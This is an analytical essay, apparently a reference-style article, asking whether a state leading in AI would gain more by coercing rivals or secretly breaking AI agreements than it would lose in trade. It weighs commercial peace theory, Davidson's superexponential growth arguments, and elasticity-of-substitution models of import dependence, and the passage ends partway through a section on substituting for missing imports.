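# Whether the gains from exploiting an AI lead would outweigh the trade lost by coercion or broken agreements

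## What a leading AI state would gain and lose by coercion or defection

An AI lead is a state's advantage over its rivals in the quality, quantity and use of advanced AI. The United States and China lead the field, and many people in Washington describe the contest between them as a race with a prize for the winner. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the best people. In 2026 President Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both statements and argues against racing.

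It is less clear what the leading state would gain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists some possibilities, such as new kinds of weapons, devastating cyberattacks and expertly designed influence operations, but stresses that all of these are speculative. A state with such capabilities could try to take things that other states would otherwise keep. But it might well still be trading with those states, and it would put that trade at risk. Whether the prospect of losing trade restrains states is an old question in international relations, and AI may greatly increase what a state could gain by taking that risk.

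### Trade as a reason not to fight

According to the commercial peace thesis, trade makes states less likely to fight. The idea goes back to Montesquieu and to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1795 that the spirit of commerce cannot coexist with war. In the early twentieth century, Norman Angell argued that modern economies had become so dependent on each other that war was no longer profitable.

The central mechanism is opportunity cost, which for war is the consumption a country would lose by moving from peace to war, including what it would lose from reduced trade. War usually destroys or curtails trade between the countries fighting, so the more valuable that trade is, the more each side gives up by going to war. The same reasoning applies to acts short of war if partners would respond by cutting off trade. Commercial restraint is the deterrent effect of prospective trade losses on such acts.

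Realists, who start from the competition between states for power and security, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay in *International Security*, contrasts the liberal view that interdependence raises the cost of war with the realist view that it makes states vulnerable. Realists argue that a vulnerable state may try to seize the resources and markets it needs. The essay finds considerable evidence for both views, and the wider record on trade and war is mixed.

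Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, tried to resolve the dispute in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). His trade expectations theory is that leaders respond more to the trade they expect than to the trade they have now. A dependent state has a reason to behave moderately if it expects trade to continue, but a reason to act before its partners do if it expects them to cut it off. *This Means War. Or Does It?*, the University of Virginia's short account of the book, gives China after 1985 as a case of good expectations and moderate behaviour, and Japan from 1930 to 1941 as the reverse.

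McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) debated the book with Copeland in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, where he explained how he measures dependence. In his example, a country without trade has an output of 100, and opening to trade raises it to 110. Its industries then specialise around foreign supplies and customers, so when a partner cuts off the trade, output falls to 85, below its original level. Copeland measures the country's dependence as 25, the full drop from 110 to 85. He says liberals count only the 10 it gained from trade, and realists count only the 15 by which it ends up worse off than if it had never traded.

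Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objected that the drop to 85 need not last, because a country can rebuild the industries it gave up and return to 100. Copeland replied that recovering over five years is little comfort if rivals have meanwhile grown to 115, 120 and 130. His reply assumes that the leaders of great powers care about national security, and hence relative power, and not about their citizens' consumption for its own sake. This assumption matters a good deal for AI, because a rupture that shrank every large economy by the same proportion would be a heavy loss to a government concerned with consumption but no loss to one concerned only with its rank.

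Two critics doubt that the theory is as new as Copeland thinks. Benjamin Fordham, in the same roundtable, argues that opportunity cost always meant the expected value of future commerce, and that scholars used current trade as a proxy because they could measure it. Gartzke similarly argues that a state that trades now and a state that will trade later if it stays at peace both stand to lose future trade by fighting, so the opportunity-cost argument applies equally to both. Copeland replies that current trade can be a very bad proxy. Germany traded heavily between 1900 and 1914 while its leaders had good reason to fear being cut off. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little in 1972–74 but expected to trade more, which gave both a reason to keep relations calm.

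All three agree that the loss to count is future trade, which matters more for a leading AI state than their dispute over labels. A leader with modest imports today could have a great deal at stake if it expects AI to multiply what it buys and sells. But the prospect of losing trade restrains a leader only if it expects its partners to keep trading with it as long as it behaves well. If it expects them to cut it off whatever it does, perhaps because they fear its lead, it loses little by coercing them or breaking agreements.

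### Coercion, defection and the size of the prize

Coercion means using threats or force to make another state give up something it would otherwise keep. A threat counts even if the state making it never carries it out. For example, the leader might threaten to take down a smaller country's power grid unless that country sells it all of next year's output of essential chip-making machines at the leader's price.

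Defection means breaking an agreement, such as one to limit AI development or share its benefits, for one's own gain. Suppose the leader and its main rival have agreed to cap the computing power used to train any single AI system. The leader then exceeds the cap in a hidden data centre, hoping to gain a lead the rival cannot close.

Coercion or defection could cause a rupture, the sudden loss of most trade and investment with one or more major partners. The target of a threat knows about it at once, but a leader that secretly breaks an agreement loses no trade until someone discovers the breach, and by then the leader may already have what it wanted.

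The most a lead might offer is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 for technological and other superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition. Patell and Guest use a more demanding one, which requires the holder to be able to get its preferred outcomes across all levers of power. It also requires the holder to be able to keep that position indefinitely, which Bostrom's definition does not.

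Nobody knows whether such an advantage is attainable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* describes the belief that AI would at some point let the front-runner make its lead permanent, perhaps through cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Patell and Guest doubt this because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, and doing so against a nuclear power would require several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. Rendall and colleagues report the further objections that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superhuman AI and that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

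A state can coerce a neighbour or break a treaty with an AI lead far too small for world domination. A lead large enough for domination could remove the penalty for such behaviour as well as the resistance to it. States usually punish one another over repeated dealings, but Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage might outgrow the international system altogether, or stop caring how others treat it.

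### When exploiting a lead would pay

Call the value to the leader of keeping its lead and trading peacefully V. Call the value of successful coercion or defection W, before subtracting any costs, and let p be the chance of success. T is the trade the leader can expect to lose by trying. C covers all the other costs, such as war, retaliation and lost allies. If a failed attempt leaves the leader where it was, minus the costs, then an attempt is worth

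p × W + (1 − p) × V − T − C

on average. That exceeds V, the value of staying peaceful, only when

p × (W − V) > T + C.

W − V is how much more the leader would gain by coercion or defection than by keeping its lead peacefully. Exploiting the lead therefore leaves the leader better off only if the chance of success times this extra gain exceeds the trade lost plus all other costs.

Most mistakes in this comparison involve the baseline, which should be a peaceful lead. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leader's economy would be worth 100 without AI, 300 with a peaceful lead and 330 with successful coercion. Coercion then adds 30 if it succeeds, or 18 in expectation at a 60% chance of success. If lost trade and other costs come to 25, it does not pay. Measuring from a world without AI would put the gain at 230 and its expected value at 138, making trade losses of this size seem unimportant,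 but the leader would get 200 of that 230 without coercing anybody. If successful coercion raised the economy's value to 400 instead of 330, the expected gain over a peaceful lead would be 60, and the attempt would pay despite costs of 25.

A leading state could do very well by peaceful means. Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively concludes that such a country could probably come to produce nearly all of the world's output through faster growth alone, without using aggression or breaking any international norm. It thinks this would require a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying the country's technology. Patell and Guest say that ruling the world as a tyrant may be a good deal worse for the United States than outgrowing and out-innovating its adversaries, but they doubt that this difference alone would make an American promise of restraint believable.

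The losses should be measured against the same baseline. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war in the past to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI, chiefly that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, but they do not rule it out. A rival might attack a leader that had threatened nobody. Only the additional risk of war that coercion or defection creates belongs in C, because the rest comes with the lead itself. Likewise, T should exclude lost trade that partners would have ended anyway. T is also smaller if the leader succeeds and forces a beaten country to keep selling.

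The formula assumes the leader is indifferent to risk, but governments usually aren't. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article drawn from a chapter of Bostrom's book, notes that people are reluctant to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. It gives this as one reason the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 to establish a world government. A cautious government would act only if the expected gain were well above the expected costs.

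Patell and Guest make much the same comparison from the viewpoint of the country that fears the leader. A promise of restraint reassures that country only if the leader would lose more by breaking it than even an aggressive leader would expect to gain. The promise also has to hold after AI has transformed the leader's economy, when a financial penalty that looks enormous today, such as forfeiting assets, might look trivial. They call this the power shift problem. It is unclear whether the loss of trade would also come to look trivial, since trade may grow with the economy that depends on it.

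All of this assumes the leader still depends on foreign goods, inputs and markets. A self-sufficient state would have no trade to lose, so T would be zero.

### Four positions

Four positions on the question are worth separating:

1. **The gains would dwarf the trade losses.** An economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover from a break in trade, and Forethought suggests that a leader might readily accept so brief a setback if it ended up economically dominant over its rivals.
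2. **The trade losses would grow along with AI output.** If a fast-growing economy still cannot do without certain foreign inputs, losing them holds back a larger output, and the cost of a rupture rises with the prize.
3. **Exploiting a lead adds little to holding it peacefully.** A leader can grow rich and powerful while trading with everyone, and Rendall and colleagues note the possibility that AI-driven growth would largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict.
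4. **Trade losses change the terms of a bargain.** A leader with much to lose may settle for less, but its opponent may also press harder because it knows this, so that, as Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe, the net effect of trade on the risk of war could go either way.

These positions differ on three points. The first is how large and lasting the gain from an AI lead would be, which largely determines W − V. If rivals catch up within a year or two, the gain may be small compared with a decade of lost trade. The second is how much a rupture would harm a fast-growing economy, especially whether growth makes the missing inputs easier to replace or makes each month without them more damaging. The third is whether governments facing a large prize have considered trade losses at all, since, as Gartzke remarks, opportunity costs that nobody anticipates are irrelevant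 to the decision.

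## The case that the gains would dwarf the trade losses

This view depends mostly on how fast an AI economy would grow. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made much of the case for it in an essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He calls the essay "speculative and tentative", and it concerns peaceful growth, so using it to justify coercion goes further than the essay does. But it does explain how a country that depends on trade might come to see losing that trade as a minor loss.

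### How a lead could widen by itself

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's today, it will still be eight times as large after a century of equal growth.

AGI could end this pattern by letting a country turn output into labour. A firm today can buy more machines, but eventually it runs short of people to operate them. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can build more chips and robots, which add to its workforce and produce still more output.

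Copying the same factories and robots would make the economy grow fast, but at a steady percentage rate. Improvements in efficiency would make that rate rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that twice as many factories make twice as many AIs and robots, and if the larger population of AIs improves efficiency at all, output more than doubles. Davidson expects this to produce superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

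He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one economy starts at 1 and grows at 3% a year at first, while another starts at 2 and grows at 6% at first. The larger economy is 3.5 times the size of the smaller after 10 years, 11 times after 15 and 26 times after 16. The formula makes the larger economy's output infinite before the end of year 17, so at best it describes a period of growth before physical limits set in.

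The larger country does not have to be better at anything for this to happen, because both countries move along the same growth curve and the larger one is further along it. At 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as growth speeds up, but once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings and the leader is 128 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse get a similar result from a different accelerating curve. In their example, the leader is always one period ahead, and its economy is about 20 times the follower's after one period and about 150 times after two.

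Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that they have mostly avoided the question by assuming AI will not become that capable. He took the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculated how fast an economy could expand if it could also manufacture its own workers. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Binder assumes no new technology. He expects a slow start, because few robots and automated factories exist yet. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time and two years the next.

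Binder's estimate supports Davidson on how fast growth would be, but not on whether it would accelerate. If two automated economies both double every year, the ratio between them stays constant, so the advantage comes from automating first. Binder notes that a two-year head start means four times the production. His calculation also describes an economy that can make every input it needs, which a country cut off from essential imports cannot do.

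Davidson thinks growth could eventually be much faster still, with output doubling in weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite fruit flies, which can double their biomass in less than a week, as a hint of how fast self-copying machines might multiply, but they do not predict that an economy will grow that quickly.

### Why the leader needs half of the world's output

The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade extensively grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the rest of the world would be the larger economy, with 75%, and would outgrow the United States. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world in this way.

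This threshold matters a good deal for commercial restraint. A break in trade is a setback on the way to dominance for a country above it, but a country below it falls further behind every year if the other countries hold together. Davidson also doesn't think the United States could easily bargain its way from 25% to over half through trade, since the other countries would know how badly it would do without them.

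AI might take it over the threshold instead. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would be 8 to 3, and the United States would produce a little over 70% of world output. The same relative growth would raise China's share from about 20% to two thirds.

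The analogy is loose. Britain took four centuries to reach only 8%, which is weak evidence about whether a country that starts at 25% could multiply its output relative to everyone else's by the same factor. The leader would also need foreign factories and suppliers to reach 70%, so it would have to get there before any break in trade.

A bloc could reach the one-half threshold sooner. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would fall below half if Australia left. A leader that needs its allies to reach the threshold can't risk a break with them, even if it could withstand one with everyone else.

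Allies might also worry that some members of their bloc could later outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that no bloc forms. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together anyway, and that a single country has less to fear because its government can stop part of the economy from splitting off.

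### How much time a rupture would cost

A country with more than half of world output is not necessarily self-sufficient. No country could make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-printing machines, already knows.

Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the leader had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterwards and would go on to outgrow the rest.

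The result depends heavily on every economy shrinking by the same proportion. If a leader with 55% of world output shrinks to a third of its size, it keeps about 18% of the original world total. The other countries, which start with 45%, would have to lose at least 59% of their output for the leader to keep its majority. If the leader starts with 70%, it keeps about 23%, and the others would need to lose only 22% of their output. Only a leader that starts well above half of world output could lose a much larger share of its economy than its rivals and keep its majority.

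A government might still refuse to give up two thirds of its output. Davidson's answer is that fast growth would make the setback short. If output falls by a fraction d and then grows at a continuous rate g, the time it takes to regain its old level is

−ln(1 − d) / g

A fall to one third takes 1.6 doublings to make up, however long each doubling lasts. The table compares this with a 10% fall.

| Growth after the rupture | Time to make up a 10% fall | Time to make up a fall to one third |
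| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% a year | 5.3 years | 55 years |
| 30% a year | 5 months | 4.2 years |
| Doubling every 20 months | 3 months | 2.6 years |
| Doubling every year | 8 weeks | 19 months |
| Doubling every month | 5 days | 7 weeks |

Recovering from a threefold fall in output would take most of a lifetime at today's growth rates, but less than two months if the economy doubled every month. Davidson writes of a setback lasting a few weeks, which requires doubling times of about a month or less. But he expects physical capital to double only about once a year just after AGI arrives, and at that rate recovery would take 19 months. A government would certainly notice a setback that long, though it might still accept it.

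The table also assumes that the economy keeps growing at the same rate after the rupture. In Davidson's equation, a smaller economy grows more slowly, so an economy that was doubling every year before it fell to a third of its size would need about 2.9 years to recover, rather than 1.6. Recovery could also be faster than either figure, because factories idled by a missing part can restart once someone finds a substitute. Even after the economy regains its old size, it may still be well behind where it would have been with trade.

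### Decoupling slowly, or threatening to

A leader could also withdraw from trade in stages, so that its growth slows but its output never falls. Davidson finds this especially plausible. Suppose an economy would double every year with trade, and that decoupling eventually leaves it with a third of the output it would otherwise have had. If it spreads that loss evenly over four years, it ends up 5.3 times its starting size instead of 16 times. The loss is still enormous, but output rises every year. A country growing at 2% a year would have to spread the same loss over about 55 years to keep its output from falling.

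The leader controls the pace of decoupling only if it is the one that withdraws. A country it has threatened or broken an agreement with can stop selling to it immediately. Gradual decoupling therefore helps an aggressive leader mainly if it decouples before making threats. Partners who expected this would have a reason to act early, as Copeland's theory of trade expectations predicts.

A leader may be able to get its way without losing any trade, by only threatening a rupture. Each side's strength in a negotiation depends partly on what it gets if the talks fail, and a leader that would still outgrow the world after a rupture does well even then. Davidson suggests that it might use this advantage to negotiate a deal in which trade continues and output does not fall, but the leader keeps its ability to outgrow everyone else.

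For this to work, other countries must believe that the leader would accept the fall in output. The leader's government must also control what its companies sell, since Davidson expects them to pursue their own profits and spread the leader's technology abroad. The threat may also be coercion, which goes beyond growing faster than other countries.

### From outgrowing other countries to exploiting them

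Davidson's argument supports coercion or defection only if exploiting the lead brings gains that growth alone would not. Defection is the clearest case, because an agreement to limit AI development restricts what the leader can gain peacefully, so breaking it could raise the leader's growth.

Suppose two equal economies have agreed not to automate fully, and one secretly does so two years before the other. With Binder's doubling time of one year, its output would be four times its rival's at the end of those two years. If the rival then discovered the breach and ended trade, cutting the leader's output by two-thirds, the leader would still produce a third more than its rival had before the break. With superexponential growth, the head start would be worth more the longer it stayed secret. But full automation would be hard to hide for two years, and a rival that noticed after six months would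 face a much smaller gap.

Coercion could matter most to a country near the threshold. If such a country had 45% of world output, forcing a few important economies into its trading bloc might decide whether it outgrew the others.

A larger economy would also make coercion easier. Binder argues that an automated economy would produce more of every kind of weapon than any rival, and would need no workers to build them and ever fewer soldiers to use them. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, suggests that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

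A larger economy does not by itself give a country power over a nuclear state. The American economy is many times larger than Russia's, but Russian nuclear weapons still prevent the United States from dictating to Russia. If an AI leader overcame nuclear deterrence and gained a decisive advantage, Rendall and colleagues think it could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy. Other countries might then be unable to withhold their trade.

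### When seizing property pays better than trading

Another argument for conquest does not depend on superexponential growth. Much of what a modern economy produces comes from the skill and effort of its people. An invader can occupy their country but can't easily make them work well, and the war may kill them or drive them away, so it is usually cheaper to buy what they make.

AI could change this by replacing the workers. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, wages converge on the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. Value then lies mainly in computers, machines, and the land, minerals and energy they need. An army can seize these more easily than it can seize skills.

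The conqueror could also put its own AI workers into the captured territory and go on producing what it used to import. This would raise W, the value of successful coercion, because there would be more worth taking, and lower T, the trade the leader expects to lose, because the territory would keep supplying those goods. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also predicts that automation would make trading partners seem more expendable, but the only reason it gives is that countries would become more self-sufficient.

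Restrepo's result concerns where an economy ends up as computing grows, and he does not discuss war. The years before the economy gets there could look quite different, and much of what the leader needed from abroad might still be knowledge. An army could occupy ASML's buildings without learning how to improve its machines, and it might lose the engineers who knew how.

Another difficulty is that the fast growth that would help a leader recover from lost trade also makes captured machines less valuable. Suppose the leader's stock of machines doubles every year. If it conquers a country with half as many machines, it gains what it could have built in seven months. A war that took longer than that, or destroyed much of the machinery, would be a poor investment.

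Land and mineral deposits are different, since nobody can manufacture more of them. But they may not become scarce for some time. Binder finds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth, and that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. He makes an exception for cheap oil, which would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. The economic case for conquest is therefore weaker at the start of an AI boom than later, when growth begins to reach natural limits.

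### Unclaimed resources

By then a leader might find resources that belong to nobody. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues that a country that collected the rest could raise output by a factor of about a billion, if raw materials did not run short first. A country that used a temporary lead to take over the solar system's resources would control more than 99.9% of the resources within reach.

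MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it could do this without military action, and even without making other countries poorer than before. They cite Russia as a precedent. It expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and still draws much of its power from that land. But Russia took much of the land from people who already lived there, so the example is better evidence that such gains can last than that they can be made peacefully.

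The chance of a permanent gain is perhaps the best reason to think that trade losses would not matter. Suppose a leader would end up with 60% of world output if it behaved well and 90% if it successfully exploited its lead. Suppose too that the resulting rupture would delay the whole world's growth by 19 months, and leave out all other losses. Over the 50 years after growth would otherwise have levelled off, the leader loses 19 months of its 60% to the delay, while success brings it an extra 30% for more than 48 years. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 6.5%. A government that looks only ten years ahead would want a chance of at least 38%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a temporary loss matters little compared with a permanent gain if the government looks far enough ahead.

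The argument works only if the gain is both large and permanent, and Davidson is unsure how large it would be. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, a leader with 60% of the world economy would get 60% of them, so its share would not rise. To reach 90% or more, it would need some advantage from going first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it could have one because latecomers would still have to launch against Earth's gravity, while an industry already established in space would not.

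If countries claim space resources in proportion to their output, an existing lead could still become permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Other countries will eventually catch up once it reaches the limits of technology. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system by then, the others will have at most 10% of the resources, even with equal technology.

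All of this takes time, and other countries would see it happening. Davidson sets aside the possibility that they would use force to stop the leader. He suggests that the leader might reassure them by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty, but a leader known for coercion or broken agreements would find that hard. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other states would be more likely to intervene, while they still could, if exclusive claims in space clearly violated international law. A war over those claims could harm the leader far more than losing its trade would, and it might start while the leader still needed foreign parts to build its rockets.

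## The case that trade losses grow along with AI output

Davidson measures the harm from a rupture by how long the leader takes to regain its old output. The opposing view is that the harm should be measured by how much richer the leader would have been if it had kept trading. By this standard, fast growth alone does not reduce the loss, and it can even increase it if AI can't easily replace what the country used to import.

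### The gap that remains after recovery

Suppose a leader's economy doubles every year, and a rupture in trade cuts its output by 10% without slowing its later growth. Output returns to its former level in eight weeks, but it stays 10% below what it would have been with trade. If output was 100 before the rupture, ten years later it would be 92,160 instead of 102,400. The difference is about a hundred times the country's whole output before the rupture.

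While growth continues, being eight weeks behind is the same as being 10% poorer, but the two differ once growth ends. If physical limits stop growth at the same level with or without trade, the leader reaches that level eight weeks late and loses nothing afterward, but if the missing imports lower that final level by 10%, the loss is permanent.

A 10% loss might still matter less to people who are already very rich. Economists often assume that welfare depends on the logarithm of consumption, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Let P be consumption in peace and R consumption after a rupture, and suppose AI multiplies both by a factor k. The welfare lost in the rupture is then

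ln(kP) − ln(kR) = ln(P) − ln(R)

The factor k cancels out, so a 10% fall in consumption reduces welfare by the same amount whether the economy is its present size or a thousand times larger.

The logarithmic welfare function is an assumption, and the value of extra consumption may fall faster than it implies. People would then mind the loss of trade less as they grew richer, but they would also care less about the gain from exploitation. In most of the alternatives economists use, welfare depends on a power of consumption. Multiplying every outcome by k then changes the gain and the loss by the same factor, so growth does not change their ratio.

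So far the percentage loss has stayed at 10%. It could rise or fall as AI output grows, depending on how easily that output can replace imports.

### Whether AI output can replace imports

Suppose a country makes its output, Y, from two inputs. A is what it produces at home with AI, and M is what it imports, such as minerals, components and machines:

Y = [0.9A^r + 0.1M^r]^(1/r)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At first A and M are both 1, and imports account for 10% of the value of output. The table shows the share of output the country loses when a rupture halves its imports, before and after AI multiplies A. The supply of imports before the rupture is the same in every case.

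| Elasticity of substitution | Loss when A = 1 | Loss when A = 10 | Loss when A = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 14% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 34% | 48% |
| 0.83 | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 6% | 2% | 0.6% |

With an elasticity of 0.5 (r = −1), the formula works like a job with two consecutive stages. Each unit of output takes 0.9/A hours of work at home plus 0.1/M hours on the imported part. At first, these stages take 0.9 and 0.1 hours. Halving imports doubles the import stage to 0.2 hours, so the job takes 1.1 hours instead of 1 and output falls by 9%. Once AI has made the home stage ten times as fast, that stage takes only 0.09 hours. Halving imports then lengthens the job from 0.19 to 0.29 hours, and output falls by 34%.

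With an elasticity of 2 (r = 0.5), home production can replace much of what is imported. Halving imports reduces output by 6% at first. After A has grown tenfold, imports contribute only about 3% of the value of output, and losing half of them reduces output by 2%. The percentage loss grows with A if the elasticity is below 1, shrinks if it is above 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1.

The country also saves the money it would have spent on the missing imports. If the price of imports equals what the last unit adds to output, and does not change, the net loss at an elasticity of 0.5 still grows, from about 5% of the country's income when A is 1 to about 17% when A is 10, though that is well below 34%.

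Even the larger loss leaves the country much richer than it was before AI. With A at 10 and half its imports gone, it produces 3.4 times what it did at the start, whereas with peaceful trade it would have produced 5.3 times as much. A government that looked only at the first figure might think the rupture had done it no harm.

The example also depends on foreign supplies staying fixed while AI output grows. If they grew tenfold as well, halving them would still reduce output by 9% at an elasticity of 0.5. The percentage loss rises only if imports grow more slowly than AI output. The formula is useful only for partial cuts, because at an elasticity of 1 or less it implies that a country with no imports would produce nothing, which is unrealistic for most goods.

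Fast growth can also increase the loss from a break in trade when the import is a machine. An embargo stops new deliveries but leaves the importer with the machines it already has. Leaving aside wear and spare parts, a country that planned to add 3% to its stock this year would end the year with about 3% fewer machines than planned, while one that planned to double its stock would have half as many as planned.

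### Weak links in economic models of AI

Growth economists use the same formula to argue that AI may raise output less than its abilities suggest. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, tasks that are essential but hard to improve hold back the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that growth in this model can stay limited even when machines do nearly everything.

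Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, have put numbers on the idea. They call the scarce tasks weak links. If the elasticity between tasks is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Suppose AI could do, at no cost and without limit, tasks that now make up a share s of GDP. With an elasticity of σ, GDP would rise by a factor of

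(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Cognitive work makes up perhaps a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, but would more than triple GDP at 0.75.

They take their elasticity of 0.3 between tasks from research on how easily machines replace workers. Most of the estimates they cite lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these because firms also replace workers by automating new tasks. When an elasticity is below 1, inputs that become plentiful lose income share to those that stay scarce, and they find support for this in computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share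 of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

The same point about scarce inputs follows from Restrepo's definition of bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount of the task, or the extra output from doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. An economy that gets no more of such a task can keep growing only if each additional unit becomes ever more valuable.

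The weak links in these models are mostly tasks that people do. The models leave out foreign trade, but they extend naturally to imports, because an essential machine that a country can't make for itself holds back its output in the same way as an essential job it can't automate. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can cause large losses. His examples are attacks using AI on a financial system or a virology lab, but a supplier that stops selling an essential part could do similar damage.

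The computer figures suggest that the share of income the leader spends on essential imports could show whether those imports are becoming a weak link. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, imports rise from 10% to 53% of the value of output when A grows tenfold. A small and falling share during an AI boom would count against the view that the leader was becoming more dependent on imports, but it wouldn't settle the matter, since suppliers may sell for much less than their goods are worth to the buyer.

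If weak links make a rupture costly, they also make the gains from AI smaller. A tenfold rise in A increases output 5.3 times at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 8.7 times at an elasticity of 2. Jones and Tonetti find that if machines improve as they have in American business generally, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

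Projected growth is much faster under complete automation. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, collects estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1% to 45%, mostly over about ten years. These estimates all assume that AI can only partly replace human labour. The chapter also cites a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year.

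### Foreign factories and workers

Davidson's essay supports the case for accepting trade losses, but it also gives a reason to expect larger ones. He argues that if the United States led in AGI, it would have abundant cognitive labour but would need manual workers, factories and raw materials to make full use of it. Most of these are in other countries. He therefore expects very large gains from trade, with American AI systems telling German workers how to use German factories to build robots and other new technology.

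More AI labour would make each foreign factory more useful to the leader, and more foreign factories would give the AI more to do. Forethought presents this as a reason the leader's technology would spread, but it also affects how much the leader would lose if trade broke down. The leader would lose both the imports it needed and the customers who paid for its AI. Davidson thinks a ban on selling AI services abroad would massively reduce American companies' revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

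How much this restrains the leader depends on who gets the gains. A single American company selling AI labour at monopoly prices might capture most of them. If several companies competed, Davidson thinks their German customers could keep most of the gains, and a break in trade would then hurt Germany more than the United States. American companies might also buy up foreign factories. That would bring more of the profits home but leave much of the leader's wealth where other governments could seize it.

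The American government already treats foreign suppliers as important to its lead. The White House describes Pax Silica as a partnership on AI supply chains. Its members include Japan, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. This is evidence of dependence today, when AI still does only part of the work. Davidson's argument about German factories concerns the years just after AGI, when most of the world's workers and machines would still be outside the United States. He expects production to stay spread across the world as robots build more robots, but a leader that built enough robots at home could reduce its dependence.

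### How long it would take to replace missing imports

The usual reply is that substitution gets easier with time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, is about whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI from rapidly improving itself. He notes that most estimates of elasticity measure how output responds within about a year, and that longer-run estimates tend to be higher. One explanation, which Charles Jones suggested in 2003, is that firms can't make good use of a suddenly plentiful input at first, but later invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Over the long run the elasticity may be close to 1.

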